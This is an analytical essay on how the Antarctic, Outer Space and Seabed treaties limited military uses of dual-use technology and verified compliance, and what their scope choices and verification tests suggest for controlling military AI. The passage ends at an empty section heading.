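# Verifying promises not to weaponize a dual-use technology: what the Antarctic, outer space and seabed treaties offer for AI

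## The three treaties and the problem they share with AI

The Antarctic Treaty (1959), the Outer Space Treaty (1967) and the Seabed Treaty (1971) are arms control agreements that each restrict military activity in a region where nobody lives permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated them with other governments during the Cold War, and all three are still in force. Civilian work continued in these regions as scientists ran Antarctic stations, governments launched rockets and oceanographers surveyed the sea floor, often with equipment that an armed force could have used without modification. The parties therefore had to promise something narrower than staying away, and each needed a way to tell whether the others were keeping that promise.

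Governments that want to limit the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar task, and most of their promises so far are voluntary. The older treaties are a useful comparison because their drafters approached the task in three different ways, and each treaty has been applied for more than fifty years.

### Where the treaties came from

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. They were the two superpowers, the seven countries that claim parts of the continent (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom), and Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Activity in Antarctica at the time was mostly scientific. Expeditions from many countries had worked there side by side during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957 and 1958, and the treaty's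 preamble, as printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), gives that cooperation as a reason for the agreement. The military worry was largely American. Ryan Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, writes that Washington led the negotiations partly out of fear that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons on the continent. The signatories agreed to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes only and froze the territorial claims, some of which overlap. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) counts 58 parties as of January 2026, of which 29 are "consultative parties". These parties may inspect any station in Antarctica, and a state that joins later earns the status by doing substantial research there, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains in *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023).

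The Outer Space Treaty took ten years of argument. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a short history published with the treaty's text, American officials proposed international verification of tests of space objects in early 1957. The Soviet Union, which was then testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, declined. For some years afterwards, Soviet negotiators would discuss peaceful use of space only if the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad, a condition the Western powers refused. The deadlock broke in the autumn of 1963, shortly after the two sides signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that his government wanted an agreement against orbiting nuclear weapons. Adlai Stevenson, the American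 ambassador, said the United States had no intention of putting such weapons in space, and the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution calling on all states to refrain from doing so.

The United States and the Soviet Union both offered to forgo nuclear bombs in orbit at a time when their space programmes were growing fast. They submitted draft treaties on the same day, 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered the whole of outer space, and the Americans accepted the wider coverage. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967 and took effect on 10 October that year. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties at the start of 2025. All the major space powers are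 among them.

Technical and commercial interest in the seabed came before military use. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty*, better ocean technology in the 1960s drew attention to the almost untouched resources of the ocean floor, and governments began to worry that a scramble without clear rules would end in conflict. They also feared that some state would use the seabed for military installations, including launchers for nuclear weapons. In August 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the United Nations reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly set up a committee that December, and the military side of the question went to the disarmament conference in Geneva, then called the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. The resulting treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and took effect on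 18 May 1972. SIPRI listed 95 parties at the beginning of 2023, including the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom. China joined only in 1991, according to the Dutch government's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*, and France has not joined.

### Acting early, and setting precedents

The U.S. Department of State calls the Antarctic and space agreements "nonarmament" treaties because they were meant to keep weapons out of a region rather than remove them. President Richard Nixon applied the same reasoning to the seabed. In *Letter From President Nixon to the U.S. Representative*, the instructions to his Geneva delegation that the White House released on 18 March 1969, he wrote that a seabed agreement would, like the two before it, "prevent an arms race before it had a chance to start".

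Acting early made these promises easy to make. Stevenson gave up orbital weapons that his government did not plan to build. The rest of Nixon's letter shows how different the bargaining was where arsenals already existed. In it, he also asks the delegation to work for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which disagreement over verification had blocked, and for an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. A few days earlier, the head of the delegation, Gerard Smith (1969), had told the White House in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the seabed was the only item before the conference that appeared negotiable. The success of the three treaties could mean that early action works or that states readily give up what they did not much want, and the evidence fits both readings.

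Military AI is at least partly past that stage. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe the Pentagon's use of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-driven intelligence platform, in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They think there may still be time to act on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, because armed forces have not yet built their doctrine around them. That may be right for fully autonomous weapons, but it looks too late to prevent the use of software that helps officers find and rank targets. A treaty would have to restrict a tool already in service.

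Antarctica was also an easy case because it was remote from the superpowers' other disputes. Musto's article *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (*Polar Record*, 2019) finds that the United States at first justified arms control there as an isolated case. The Eisenhower administration liked the prospect that terms for so distant a place would not affect the wider disarmament talks. Musto explains that the United States, then the strongest nuclear power, did not want to bind itself in Antarctica to provisions it might oppose elsewhere.

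On 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the Antarctic Treaty was signed, President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that states apply its principles to outer space. Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation, told Congress that the treaty was a precedent in disarmament and in the law of space, and that it would give the United States practical experience of inspections. He added that a country that rejected the treaty would lose credibility when it continued to demand verified arms control elsewhere.

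Later negotiators borrowed the Antarctic Treaty's general idea and some of its wording, but they were more selective about its specific terms. The United States wanted unrestricted inspection in outer space, as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union successfully argued that visits there had to be arranged in advance for safety. For the seabed, the Soviet Union sought a ban on all military activity, while the United States insisted on banning only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In each case, a great power had accepted a term in Antarctica but refused it in a place that mattered more to it. This is a reason for caution about applying Antarctic methods to AI, because states' willingness to open their polar stations is weak evidence that they would open a laboratory on which they think their security depends.

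### The terms of the problem

A *dual-use technology* is one that serves both civilian and military ends. The Antarctic Treaty explicitly allows its parties to use "military personnel or equipment for scientific research or for any other peaceful purpose". A navy may therefore use a transport aircraft to bring glaciologists to Antarctica, but the treaty prohibits using the same aircraft to bring troops for military purposes.

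A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or AI, is useful in almost every activity and so has no single military form. The nearest example in the treaties is the generator at an Antarctic station, which the drafters never tried to restrict. It powers the laboratory and the kitchen, but it would power a military radar equally well, and inspecting it would not show which of these it was for. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but some dual-use technologies, such as rockets, have only a small number of civilian and military uses.

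*Demilitarization* is a ban on all military activity in an area, not just on particular weapons. Antarctica is the clear example, because its treaty bans "any measures of a military nature". The seabed is not demilitarized, because its treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and others of comparable effect) and the installations built for them. American negotiators cared about this difference. When the Soviet Union proposed a new draft in August 1969, Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, urged a quick and positive reply because the draft was aimed at "denuclearization rather than demilitarization", which brought it much closer to the American position.

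*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its promise. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the consultative parties may send observers to inspect one another's stations, ships and aircraft, and the observers' reports go to all the consultative parties. If an observer reports a crate of radio equipment, someone still has to judge whether the equipment breaks the treaty.

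States can also watch each other from a distance without anyone's permission, using *national technical means*, which are their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and sensors. The United States relied on them in 1963, when it supported the General Assembly's resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit even though the resolution had no verification provisions. According to the U.S. Department of State, American officials estimated that their space-tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough. Such tracking shows that an object is in orbit and where it is going, but it is harder to determine whether the object carries a warhead.

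### How often anyone checks

Many arms control agreements have no procedure for checking compliance. Wan and colleagues reviewed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, which they call verified compliance, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. At the second level, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, parties may raise concerns with each other but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight, and it contains the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total.

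They also found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that states agree to verification only at political moments when rivals feel highly vulnerable yet trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

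These figures are a first pass from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, at which about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the Centre's data. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Research Sprint* (2026), the call for applications, asked for teams of two to four people. The count gives every agreement the same weight, so a forgotten regional pact matters as much as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. One heading in the write-up also misstates the result as 40% of all regulated weapons, although the team counted agreements. The scale suits some treaties badly. The Antarctic Treaty pioneered inspection and gives inspectors wide access, but it does not meet the definition of the top level because the inspectors work for rival governments rather than an independent body. A large share of agreements probably do rest on trust or on what states can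 see for themselves, but the exact percentage may be wrong.

Where states did agree to thorough checking, having something definite to look for usually helped. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, another product of the Uppsala sprint, describe the thirty American inspectors who lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Any missile had to leave by the gate, so the inspectors watched every truck that came out to confirm that none carried the SS-20, which the two countries had banned. With AI, by contrast, as Wan and colleagues observe, developers can build an autonomous weapons system on civilian hardware, and an armed force can use a model made for logistics or surveillance to select targets.

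The three treaties governed places, or weapons that an inspector could recognise. AI is software that runs in ordinary data centres, which look much the same from outside whether they do civilian or military work.

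## Choosing what to prohibit: a place, an object or a purpose

The drafters of a promise not to weaponize a technology must decide its *scope*, meaning what it prohibits. They can prohibit all military activity in a place, the deployment of an object, the pursuit of a purpose, or a particular act. The three treaties use all four approaches, sometimes within a single article, and most of their gaps result from this choice of scope.

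### The wording of the three bans

The Antarctic Treaty covers a place. Article I of the UN-published text reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases and fortifications, manoeuvres, and tests of any type of weapon. The drafters put "inter alia" before the ban and "such as" before the examples, so the list is not exhaustive. A government could not justify a military listening post in Antarctica on the grounds that the article does not mention listening posts.

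Article V of the same treaty prohibits two acts, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article I would already rule out a nuclear weapon test, so Article V extends the ban to explosions with a civilian aim, such as digging a harbour. Nobody therefore has to work out why a state set off an explosion. The rule can still change, because if all the consultative parties join a later international agreement on nuclear explosions and waste, its rules will apply in Antarctica too.

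Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, as published by the U.S. Department of State, has two tiers. The first bans certain objects everywhere in space. The parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, install them on the Moon or another celestial body, or station them anywhere else in space. The second is stricter but applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which the parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". There they may not build military bases, installations or fortifications, test weapons of any type, or hold military manoeuvres.

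This list is almost the same as the Antarctic one, but the negotiators left out the general ban on military measures and the words "such as". If an army sent a rover to watch another country's lunar lander, the list would not cover it, and a critic would have to argue that the activity was not "peaceful".

The Seabed Treaty prohibits placing certain objects on the seabed. In Article I, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Seabed Treaty Text*, the parties undertake not to "emplant or emplace" on or under the sea floor any weapons of mass destruction, or any structures, launching installations or other facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". They also promise not to help or encourage any other state to do so. The treaty mentions peaceful purposes only in its preamble.

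| Clause | What it prohibits | Where | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, Article I | All military measures | South of 60° South | Rights on the high seas in that area |
| Antarctic Treaty, Article V | Nuclear explosions and disposal of radioactive waste | South of 60° South | Other uses of nuclear energy |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV, first paragraph | Weapons of mass destruction | Orbit, celestial bodies and the rest of space | Missiles in flight, conventional weapons, military satellites |
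| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV, second paragraph | Non-peaceful use, including bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres | The Moon and other celestial bodies | Orbit and the space between celestial bodies |
| Seabed Treaty, Article I | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities specifically designed for them | The sea floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Conventional weapons, detection systems, submarines, the coastal state's own zone |

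### What the parties may still do

The Antarctic Treaty, the broadest of the three bans, has a gap at sea. It applies to everything south of 60° South, including the ice shelves, but Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within that area. A warship may therefore sail through at 65° South, although its crew may not land for an exercise. It is less clear whether the warship may hold an exercise at sea, because Article I forbids military manoeuvres. The wording suggests that it may, since Article VI says that "nothing in the present Treaty" affects high-seas rights.

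The Outer Space Treaty prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit, or installing or stationing them in space. A long-range missile does none of these, because it carries its warhead through space to the target in a single arc. A ban on carrying nuclear weapons through space would have outlawed the land-based missiles on which both superpowers relied. The Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, a Soviet design for sending nuclear warheads to their targets through space, was a less clear case. The warhead would complete only part of an orbit, and the treaty does not specify how much of a circuit counts as being in orbit. *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023), a study of how the meaning of "peaceful" in space law changed, reports that rumours of the system were circulating in the United States before the treaty.

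The first tier also does not prohibit conventional weapons. Grunert (2021), in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?*, draws the usual conclusion that states may put these weapons in orbit, along with most kinds of military satellite. Grunert is a US Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, but the treaty's text supports his reading. He adds that the treaty does not forbid states to develop anti-satellite weapons. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, and Russia tested ground-launched and space-based anti-satellite weapons in the year or so before he wrote.

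This gap is no longer hypothetical. On 14 September 2026, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink told a military conference near Washington that "the United States now has on-orbit space control weapons". AP (2026) reported this as the first American confirmation of weapons deployed in space, and the U.S. Space Force repeated the announcement the next day in *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) noted that Meink did not disclose whether the weapons destroy their targets by impact or work in some other way. Asked on stage for more, he replied that he had chosen the phrase carefully and would only repeat it, according to Marcia Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026).

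Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks such weapons, told Smith that the official might mean jammers, which interfere with signals and create no debris. Russia and China have jammers in orbit, she said, and she assumed that the United States did too. She had not previously heard an official acknowledge a purpose-built weapon in space, as distinct from a satellite that could double as one. Article IV would allow both jammers and the space-based interceptors that the Pentagon is developing for its Golden Dome missile defence. The United States has separately pledged not to carry out anti-satellite tests that create debris, but that pledge does not keep weapons out of orbit.

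The seabed treaty's main geographical exception is a zone 12 miles wide along each coast. The treaty does not restrict what the coastal state does there, even with nuclear weapons. It does restrict other states, except beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, where the treaty does not apply at all and the coastal state is sovereign anyway. Many countries then claimed territorial waters narrower than 12 miles, which left a strip between the two limits. Dore (1982), in *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space*, explains that an early draft was so unclear about this strip that one state could arguably have planted weapons within 12 miles of another's shore. The final text closes that loophole.

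Isaak Dore, a law professor, finds several other gaps in the treaty. Its wording suggests that it bans only weapons fixed to the sea floor, so it does not cover missile submarines, even when they lie on the bottom. The American delegate confirmed this at the disarmament conference in 1970, arguing that submarines should count as ships. Dore thinks the same reasoning would exempt "creepy-crawlies", proposed vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons slowly along the bottom or rest there indefinitely. The treaty also does not define a nuclear weapon, which leaves some doubt about whether it bans nuclear explosives meant for mining. The drafters of the 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons in Latin America had dealt with that problem by defining a nuclear weapon partly by whether its characteristics suited it to war.

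The submarine exemption is by far the most important of these. Navies already kept nuclear missiles at sea in submarines, which were hard to find because they moved. The Seabed Treaty prohibited a possible alternative, placing missiles on the seabed, but did not restrict the submarines.

### Two readings of "peaceful purposes"

All three treaties use the phrase "peaceful purposes" without defining it. It can be read as *non-military*, which excludes even defensive military activity, or as *non-aggressive*, which allows any military activity that complies with the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force.

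The United States at first took "peaceful" to mean non-military. On 10 October 1957, six days after the launch of Sputnik, its ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed an inspection system to ensure that every launch into space had a peaceful and scientific purpose. Grunert emphasises that Lodge did not make the offer depend on progress in other arms talks. Giulia Persoz, who went through the UN records, finds that all the main participants in the disarmament talks (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) used "peaceful" in this sense at the time.

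Spy satellites changed the American position. A policy adopted under President Eisenhower in 1959 ordered officials to study how to define the phrase to best serve American interests, and noted that peaceful use did not necessarily exclude military applications. The first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite flew in 1960. When Eisenhower asked the General Assembly that September to extend the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space, he proposed a ban on "warlike activities" on celestial bodies, which is much narrower than the Antarctic ban.

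Senator Albert Gore Sr. stated the new reading of "peaceful" openly on 3 December 1962, in a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee. He said the word meant "non-aggressive and beneficial", and that any activity in space should be judged by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter. He also gave a practical reason, which was that there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space".

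Few governments followed him at the time. By 1964, according to Persoz, ten delegations had called for a binding rule of peaceful use throughout outer space. One of them, the United Arab Republic (now Egypt), spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which added 47 states. During the treaty negotiations, Hungary asked for a definition of "peaceful", complaining that some authorities in the United States took it to mean non-aggressive. The Soviet Union, France and Belgium described the rule for the Moon as a ban on military use.

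Persoz's main textual argument rests on Article III of the Outer Space Treaty, which applies the UN Charter, including its ban on aggression, to everything states do in space. If "peaceful" meant only non-aggressive, the promise to use the Moon exclusively for peaceful purposes would add nothing. Argentina and India proposed extending that promise to all of space, but the superpowers would not agree. Persoz infers that the superpowers understood it to forbid more than the Charter did. Dore argues similarly from the Antarctic Treaty, which follows the word "peaceful" with a ban on military measures and makes no exception for defence. The clauses that allow military personnel to do research also support this reading, because drafters who considered military activity peaceful would hardly have needed them.

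Grunert's case for the non-aggressive reading depends on where the words appear. The treaty requires exclusively peaceful use only on celestial bodies. For space in general, the phrase appears in the preamble, which helps lawyers interpret the treaty but imposes no duties. The remaining limits are Article III, which holds states to the UN Charter, and the specific ban on weapons of mass destruction. Because the drafters

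 named only those weapons, others remain lawful.

These arguments conflict less than they first appear to, because Persoz's is strong for the Moon and Grunert's for orbit. Grunert accepts that a stricter rule applies to celestial bodies. They disagree more about how much weight to give to states' later practice. Grunert reports that most spacefaring states have come to share the American reading as they discovered how useful satellites were to their own forces. He concedes that this reading is so broad that it puts "no meaningful constraint on U.S. space activity". Every American president's space policy since Jimmy Carter's in 1978 has endorsed peaceful purposes and then listed military or intelligence work among them. Persoz agrees that recent legal scholarship follows this practice, but argues that fear of rivals drove the practice, so lawyers should give it less weight than the text and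 its context.

Military satellites are so routine in orbit that few would now call them unlawful, but this practice has not produced an agreed definition of "peaceful purposes". In a collection published by the International Institute of Space Law, Cesari, Blount and Salmeri's *Peaceful Purposes* describes the phrase as still ambiguous and contested. P. J. Blount asks what it could forbid in a region that the treaty reserves for peaceful purposes but not exclusively for them. Antonino Salmeri, writing about the Moon, reports universal agreement that all military activity there is unlawful, including defensive activity. That agreement has been easy to keep so far because no state has yet had a lunar base worth defending.

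The dispute over the word "peaceful" has had little effect on the seabed. According to Dore, the Soviet Union and the non-aligned countries read it as non-military there too, but the word appears only in the treaty's preamble, and the operative article is about weapons. A state that planted a nuclear missile on the ocean floor could not excuse it as defensive, because Article I bans such weapons whatever their purpose. By contrast, a promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes would let each government adopt the reading that suited the systems it already had, as the United States did with its satellites.

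### The argument over the seabed in 1969

The seabed talks turned on the choice of scope. Both superpowers submitted drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva within about two months.

The Soviet Union presented its draft on 18 March 1969, the day the White House released President Nixon's instructions to his delegation. The draft prohibited all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast. In Dore's summary, the ban covered nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, as well as military bases, structures, installations, fortifications and "other objects of military nature". A party could inspect any installation on the seabed if it opened its own to inspection. Soviet negotiators argued that a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction could set off a conventional arms race under the sea.

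The American draft followed on 22 May. It prohibited only weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed and their fixed launch platforms, but it applied closer to shore, starting three miles out. Instead of inspection, it offered states a right to observe each other's activities without interfering and a procedure for consulting when doubts arose.

*Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, recounts that the Soviet ban would have covered submarine-detection systems fixed to the ocean floor. The United States considered these essential to its defence because they helped it find Soviet submarines. American officials also maintained that weapons of mass destruction were the urgent problem, and that nobody could verify complete demilitarization because it would be almost impossible to look for every kind of weapon in waters where many states had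 claims and many kinds of work were under way.

They were confident that the narrower ban could be checked. They argued that any structure able to handle nuclear devices would be large and elaborate, and that building it would involve a lot of activity that was hard to hide. A state would also have to install more than one or two weapons to make violating the treaty worth the risk. They therefore expected other parties to notice a violation without entering the structures.

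This reasoning is convincing for missile launchers but weaker for a single nuclear mine, which a ship could presumably lower to the seabed with much less activity. There the American argument relied on a guess about what a violator would think worthwhile. The detection systems and the verification problem were both reasons to prefer a narrow ban, and the American statements do not show which mattered more. A government with no listening devices on the seabed might have worried less about whether anyone could find such devices.

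The Americans also claimed that only weapons of mass destruction had enough military value to justify the expense of putting them on the seabed. Dore argues that, if so, they should have had no objection to banning conventional weapons as well. Such a ban could have allowed the detection systems, since a listening device is not a weapon. The American reply would have been that a mine or a torpedo launcher is much harder to spot than a missile base, and that a ban nobody can check gives an advantage to whoever breaks it. Most members of the disarmament committee still felt that a treaty banning only weapons of mass destruction might imply approval of the rest.

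By August the Soviet side had moved towards the American position, and on 7 October 1969 the two governments submitted a joint draft. Dore describes it as an exchange in which the United States accepted the 12-mile coastal exemption and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on weapons of mass destruction alone. The Soviet Union gave up more, because widening the exempt coastal zone by nine miles made little difference to the treaty's purpose, while limiting the ban to these weapons removed most of what the Soviet draft had prohibited.

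Other governments then forced three revisions. Their objections concerned, among other things, the rights of coastal states and a provision that would have let any nuclear power veto amendments. The superpowers dropped that provision. Instead of a broader ban, the supporters of full demilitarization got Article V, in which the parties promise to keep negotiating in good faith about further measures against an arms race on the seabed. The General Assembly approved the text on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining. In July 1971, five months after the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet Union proposed another draft that would have prohibited all military use of the seabed, but this wider ban was not adopted.

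### Breadth and checkability

Both 1969 drafts of the seabed treaty chose a method of checking that suited what they banned. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses and open every installation to inspection, while the United States wanted to ban a few large objects and watch for them from outside. The cases below, one for each kind of scope, show why these choices went together.

Suppose a government builds a radar station in Antarctica and declares that it tracks weather balloons. The Antarctic Treaty bans every military measure in a particular *place*, so the other parties need to know whether the radar also serves an air force. They cannot learn this from an aerial photograph, so someone has to enter the station, examine the equipment, question the staff and perhaps find out who receives the data. The treaty gives observers access to all areas at any time, and such a broad ban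 would have little value without that access.

A missile launcher on the ocean floor 50 miles from land is a simpler case. The treaty bans an *object*, so a navy that observes the construction and recognises a launcher has its evidence without having to establish what the launcher is for. However, the same navy would have no grounds under the treaty to object to conventional mines, a listening system or a missile submarine resting on the bottom nearby.

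The Corona satellites best show why a ban on a *purpose* is hard to verify. The same satellite and film could help American planners choose targets among Soviet missile sites or reassure Washington that no attack was coming. Even an inspector on board could not have told which use was intended, because analysts used the pictures in offices on the ground that rivals could not enter. The United States changed its definition of "peaceful" to include the satellites.

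A narrow ban permits more than a broad one and leaves more loopholes, but the parties can check it from outside. To check a broad ban, they have to let each other in almost everywhere. American negotiators in 1969 knowingly chose the narrow version, which permitted, among other things, the detection systems they wanted to keep.

Outsiders can check a narrow ban, however, only if the prohibited object looks different from the permitted ones. A nuclear launching site on the seabed would have stood out, at least if the American estimate was right. A nuclear warhead in orbit might not. Other governments could track the weapons that Meink announced and still not know whether the payload was a jammer or something that Article IV forbids. The first tier of Article IV therefore has the gaps of a narrow ban but only part of the benefit.

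AI is closer to the Corona case than to the missile launcher. A ban tied to a place would be easy to evade, because a developer can copy a trained model and run it in another data centre, and a ban on an object would need some feature that separates military models from civilian ones. Governments could instead ban a specific act whatever the motive, as Article V of the Antarctic Treaty does with nuclear explosions. They could promise, for instance, that no AI system will launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. Such a promise would avoid the argument about peaceful purposes. But it would be harder to verify than the Antarctic ban, because a nuclear explosion in Antarctica would leave traces that other states could detect, while the arrangements for who or what may order a launch are among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

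## Separating permitted from prohibited activity when the equipment is the same

The three treaties allow civilian work even where an armed force could use the same ships or antennas, so they include clauses to separate permitted from prohibited activity. The clauses depend on different facts, some of which other governments can see and some of which only the equipment's operators know.

### What each treaty allows

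The second paragraph of Article I of the Antarctic Treaty allows the use of military personnel and equipment for peaceful purposes. William Muntean, a former State Department official who led an American inspection in Antarctica in 2020, attributes this exemption to the importance of military logistics on the continent (*Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, Center for Strategic and International Studies). Few civilian organisations could have supplied a polar station in 1959.

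As a condition, Article VII, in the text published by the United Nations, requires each party to tell the others in advance about "any military personnel or equipment" it intends to bring. Such a notice is a *declaration*, a party's own account of its sites, equipment or activities. It does not prove that a soldier's work is peaceful, but the other parties can compare it with what they find. If a government declares twelve air force mechanics and visitors count forty, it has broken the notice rule, even if the other twenty-eight were doing peaceful work.

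Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty has separate rules for people and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies. As in Antarctica, military personnel may do research or other peaceful work. The equipment rule omits the word "military" and allows whatever is "necessary for peaceful exploration". An army's rover would qualify if explorers needed it to reach a crater, but a powerful camera trained on another country's base probably would not. The treaty does not specify who decides what is necessary, and Article IV has no equivalent of the Antarctic notice rule.

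The Seabed Treaty has no clause on military personnel. Apart from the weapons themselves, Article I bans only facilities "specifically designed" to store, test or use them (NTI, *Seabed Treaty Text*, 1971). The word "specifically" protects dual-use structures, so an oil company's underwater storage tank is lawful even if a missile would fit inside it. A navy that put a nuclear missile in the tank would break the treaty by placing it there, whatever the tank was designed for. The design wording therefore matters only when someone finds a suspicious structure with no weapon in it.

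### Four tests and their weaknesses

These clauses, and the disputes about them, draw on four tests.

| Test | What decides the matter | Evidence needed | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who carries out the activity | Staff lists, contracts, chain of command | Send civilians or hire a company |
| Design | What the makers built the equipment to do | Drawings, dimensions, special features | Buy ordinary equipment, or add a civilian function |
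| Use | What the operators do with it | Operating logs, the data and who receives them | Falsify the logs, or change the use in a crisis |
| Effect | What military advantage it could give | Technical study of its capability and the alternatives | Spread the capability over many small sites |

The actor test can give badly wrong results, even though uniforms are easy to see. In the American inspection of 2020, Muntean's team found military personnel at the stations of two American allies, Italy and South Korea, and reported no violation. The team also visited the site on Inexpressible Island where China was building its fifth station, later named Qinling, and saw no military personnel or equipment there, according to CSIS's *Frozen Frontiers*, a study of Chinese activity at both poles. Under a ban on soldiers, the two allies would have been in violation, while the station that worried American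 analysts most would have passed. The study also quotes a textbook from China's National Defense University, which recommends "military-civilian mixing" as the main route to a military presence in the polar regions. A state that follows this advice can pass the actor test by sending engineers in civilian clothes.

The design test works well for equipment such as a missile launch tube, which has no other use. An inspector can recognise the tube, and it remains a launch tube even if its owner's plans change. But the test would prohibit a military transport aircraft even when it carries glaciologists, and it would permit an ordinary radio that an army uses to direct ships. It also gives no clear answer for equipment built for both civilian and military users from the start, such as satellite navigation.

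The use test is the closest to the wording of the Antarctic exemption, but it is also the hardest to apply from outside. An observer who can watch a crew unload a crate still cannot see what happens to a data file after it leaves the station. Even with good evidence of peaceful use today, the observer would know little about what the operators would do in a war.

None of the three treaties uses the effect test in its exemptions, although critics of other countries' stations often rely on it. The test needs a threshold, because almost anything in Antarctica has some military value. Fox News' *China ramps up surveillance, security threat with new satellite support from Antarctica* quotes an analyst who was worried about a lidar, an instrument that studies the atmosphere with laser pulses, at China's Zhongshan station. He argued that any laser might be upgraded to one powerful enough to damage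 satellites. That standard would rule out all lidar research in Antarctica.

### Armed forces that supply the stations

The United States Navy's Military Sealift Command has sent chartered cargo ships to McMurdo, the main American station, every year since 1955, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cargo Resupply Mission to U.S. Antarctic Station Completed* (2026). The 2026 ship was a Dutch freighter, the *Plantijngracht*. Members of a navy cargo-handling battalion spent two weeks unloading 372 pieces of cargo, according to *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica* from DVIDS, the American military's media service. The cargo included dry goods and other supplies for the year, and the ship left with rubbish, old equipment and ice cores for American scientists.

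This operation fails the actor test because sailors do the work, but the drafters of the Antarctic Treaty rejected that test with such cases in mind. The freighter passes the design test, although a military transport aircraft doing the same job would fail it. The treaty relies on the use test, which is easy to apply here because an inspector can open the containers. The effect test gives the most troubling result, because a harbour, a fuel depot and crews who can unload a ship in the ice would all be useful in a war. The parties have accepted this for more than sixty years, presumably because they could not run their own stations otherwise.

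Official statements of purpose do little to settle whether an activity is permitted. *READOUT* (Boan, 2026), a navy account of an American admiral's visit to McMurdo that February, describes service members there as working to "safeguard national security interests" by keeping the continent peaceful. A suspicious government could cite the reference to national security as an admission of a military purpose, and Washington could reply that the stated aim is peace.

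The notice rule was meant to reduce such suspicion, but the parties have largely neglected it. In 2012 they moved their notices to an online database, the Electronic Information Exchange System. Muntean reports that by the 2023 treaty meeting, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, then reported for the next two seasons. Many of the filed reports are incomplete, and the treaty's secretariat has indicated that hardly any party fills in the part on military personnel and equipment.

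This undermines the main advantage of the rule. An undeclared soldier should be a warning sign, but when hardly any governments declare soldiers, a missing entry more likely reflects poor paperwork. The parties adopted a resolution at their May 2026 meeting recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use the database, according to a communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Better filing would still leave out much of the disputed equipment, because a civilian agency's antenna is not obviously "military equipment". Muntean suggests adding entries for dual-use items such as telescopes, telecommunications cables and satellite navigation equipment if the existing ones prove insufficient.

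### Satellite ground stations in Antarctica

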